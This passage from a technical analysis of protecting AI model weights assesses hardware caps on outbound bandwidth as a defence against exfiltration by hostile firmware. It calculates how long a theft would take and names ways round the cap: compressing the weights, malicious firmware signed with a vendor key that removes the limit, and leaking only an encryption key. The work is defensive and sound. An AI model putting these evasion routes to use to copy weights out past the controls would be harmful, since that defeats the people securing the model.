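A limit on outbound traffic is a safeguard in case the measures described so far fail to keep hostile firmware away from the weights. The Level 5 draft requires hardware that caps the rate at which data can leave the isolated area where the weights are kept.

If the cap is 10 megabits per second, copying out a 1 TB model takes more than nine days:

*(8 × 10¹² bits) ÷ (10⁷ bits per second) = 800,000 seconds*

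Sending the weights out at 1 megabit per second takes about 93 days, so an operator who monitors the traffic would have that long to notice. An attacker could shorten the time by compressing the weights or storing them at lower precision.

The cap works only if the model is much larger than the data that has to leave, as Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge. A busy service that produces 100,000 tokens (pieces of words) per second, at about four bytes each, sends out 400 kilobytes per second, or 1 TB in 29 days. A cap that allows this service to run would also let a thief who could use the full capacity take the model in about a month. The draft suggests removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers and combining results before they leave. Training across several sites is harder because transfers above the cap have to travel on encrypted disks, and Thiergart and colleagues concede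 that this may make such training infeasible.

The device that limits the outbound data rate has firmware too. If an operator sets the limit on a BlueField card, hostile updates signed with Nvidia's key could both steal the weights from the GPU and remove the limit. The operator should instead use a device whose firmware Nvidia doesn't sign, or a physical link that can't carry data faster than the limit. Two limiters in series from different companies are better, since the slower one sets the speed and an attacker has to defeat both. Every network path out needs a limit, including the BMC's management network.

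No practical bandwidth cap can stop very small leaks. A 32-byte encryption key crosses a 1-megabit-per-second link in a fraction of a millisecond, and a thief who already has an encrypted copy of the weights needs only that key. A cap also can't stop hostile firmware from altering the model's answers, which leave the facility as normal traffic.
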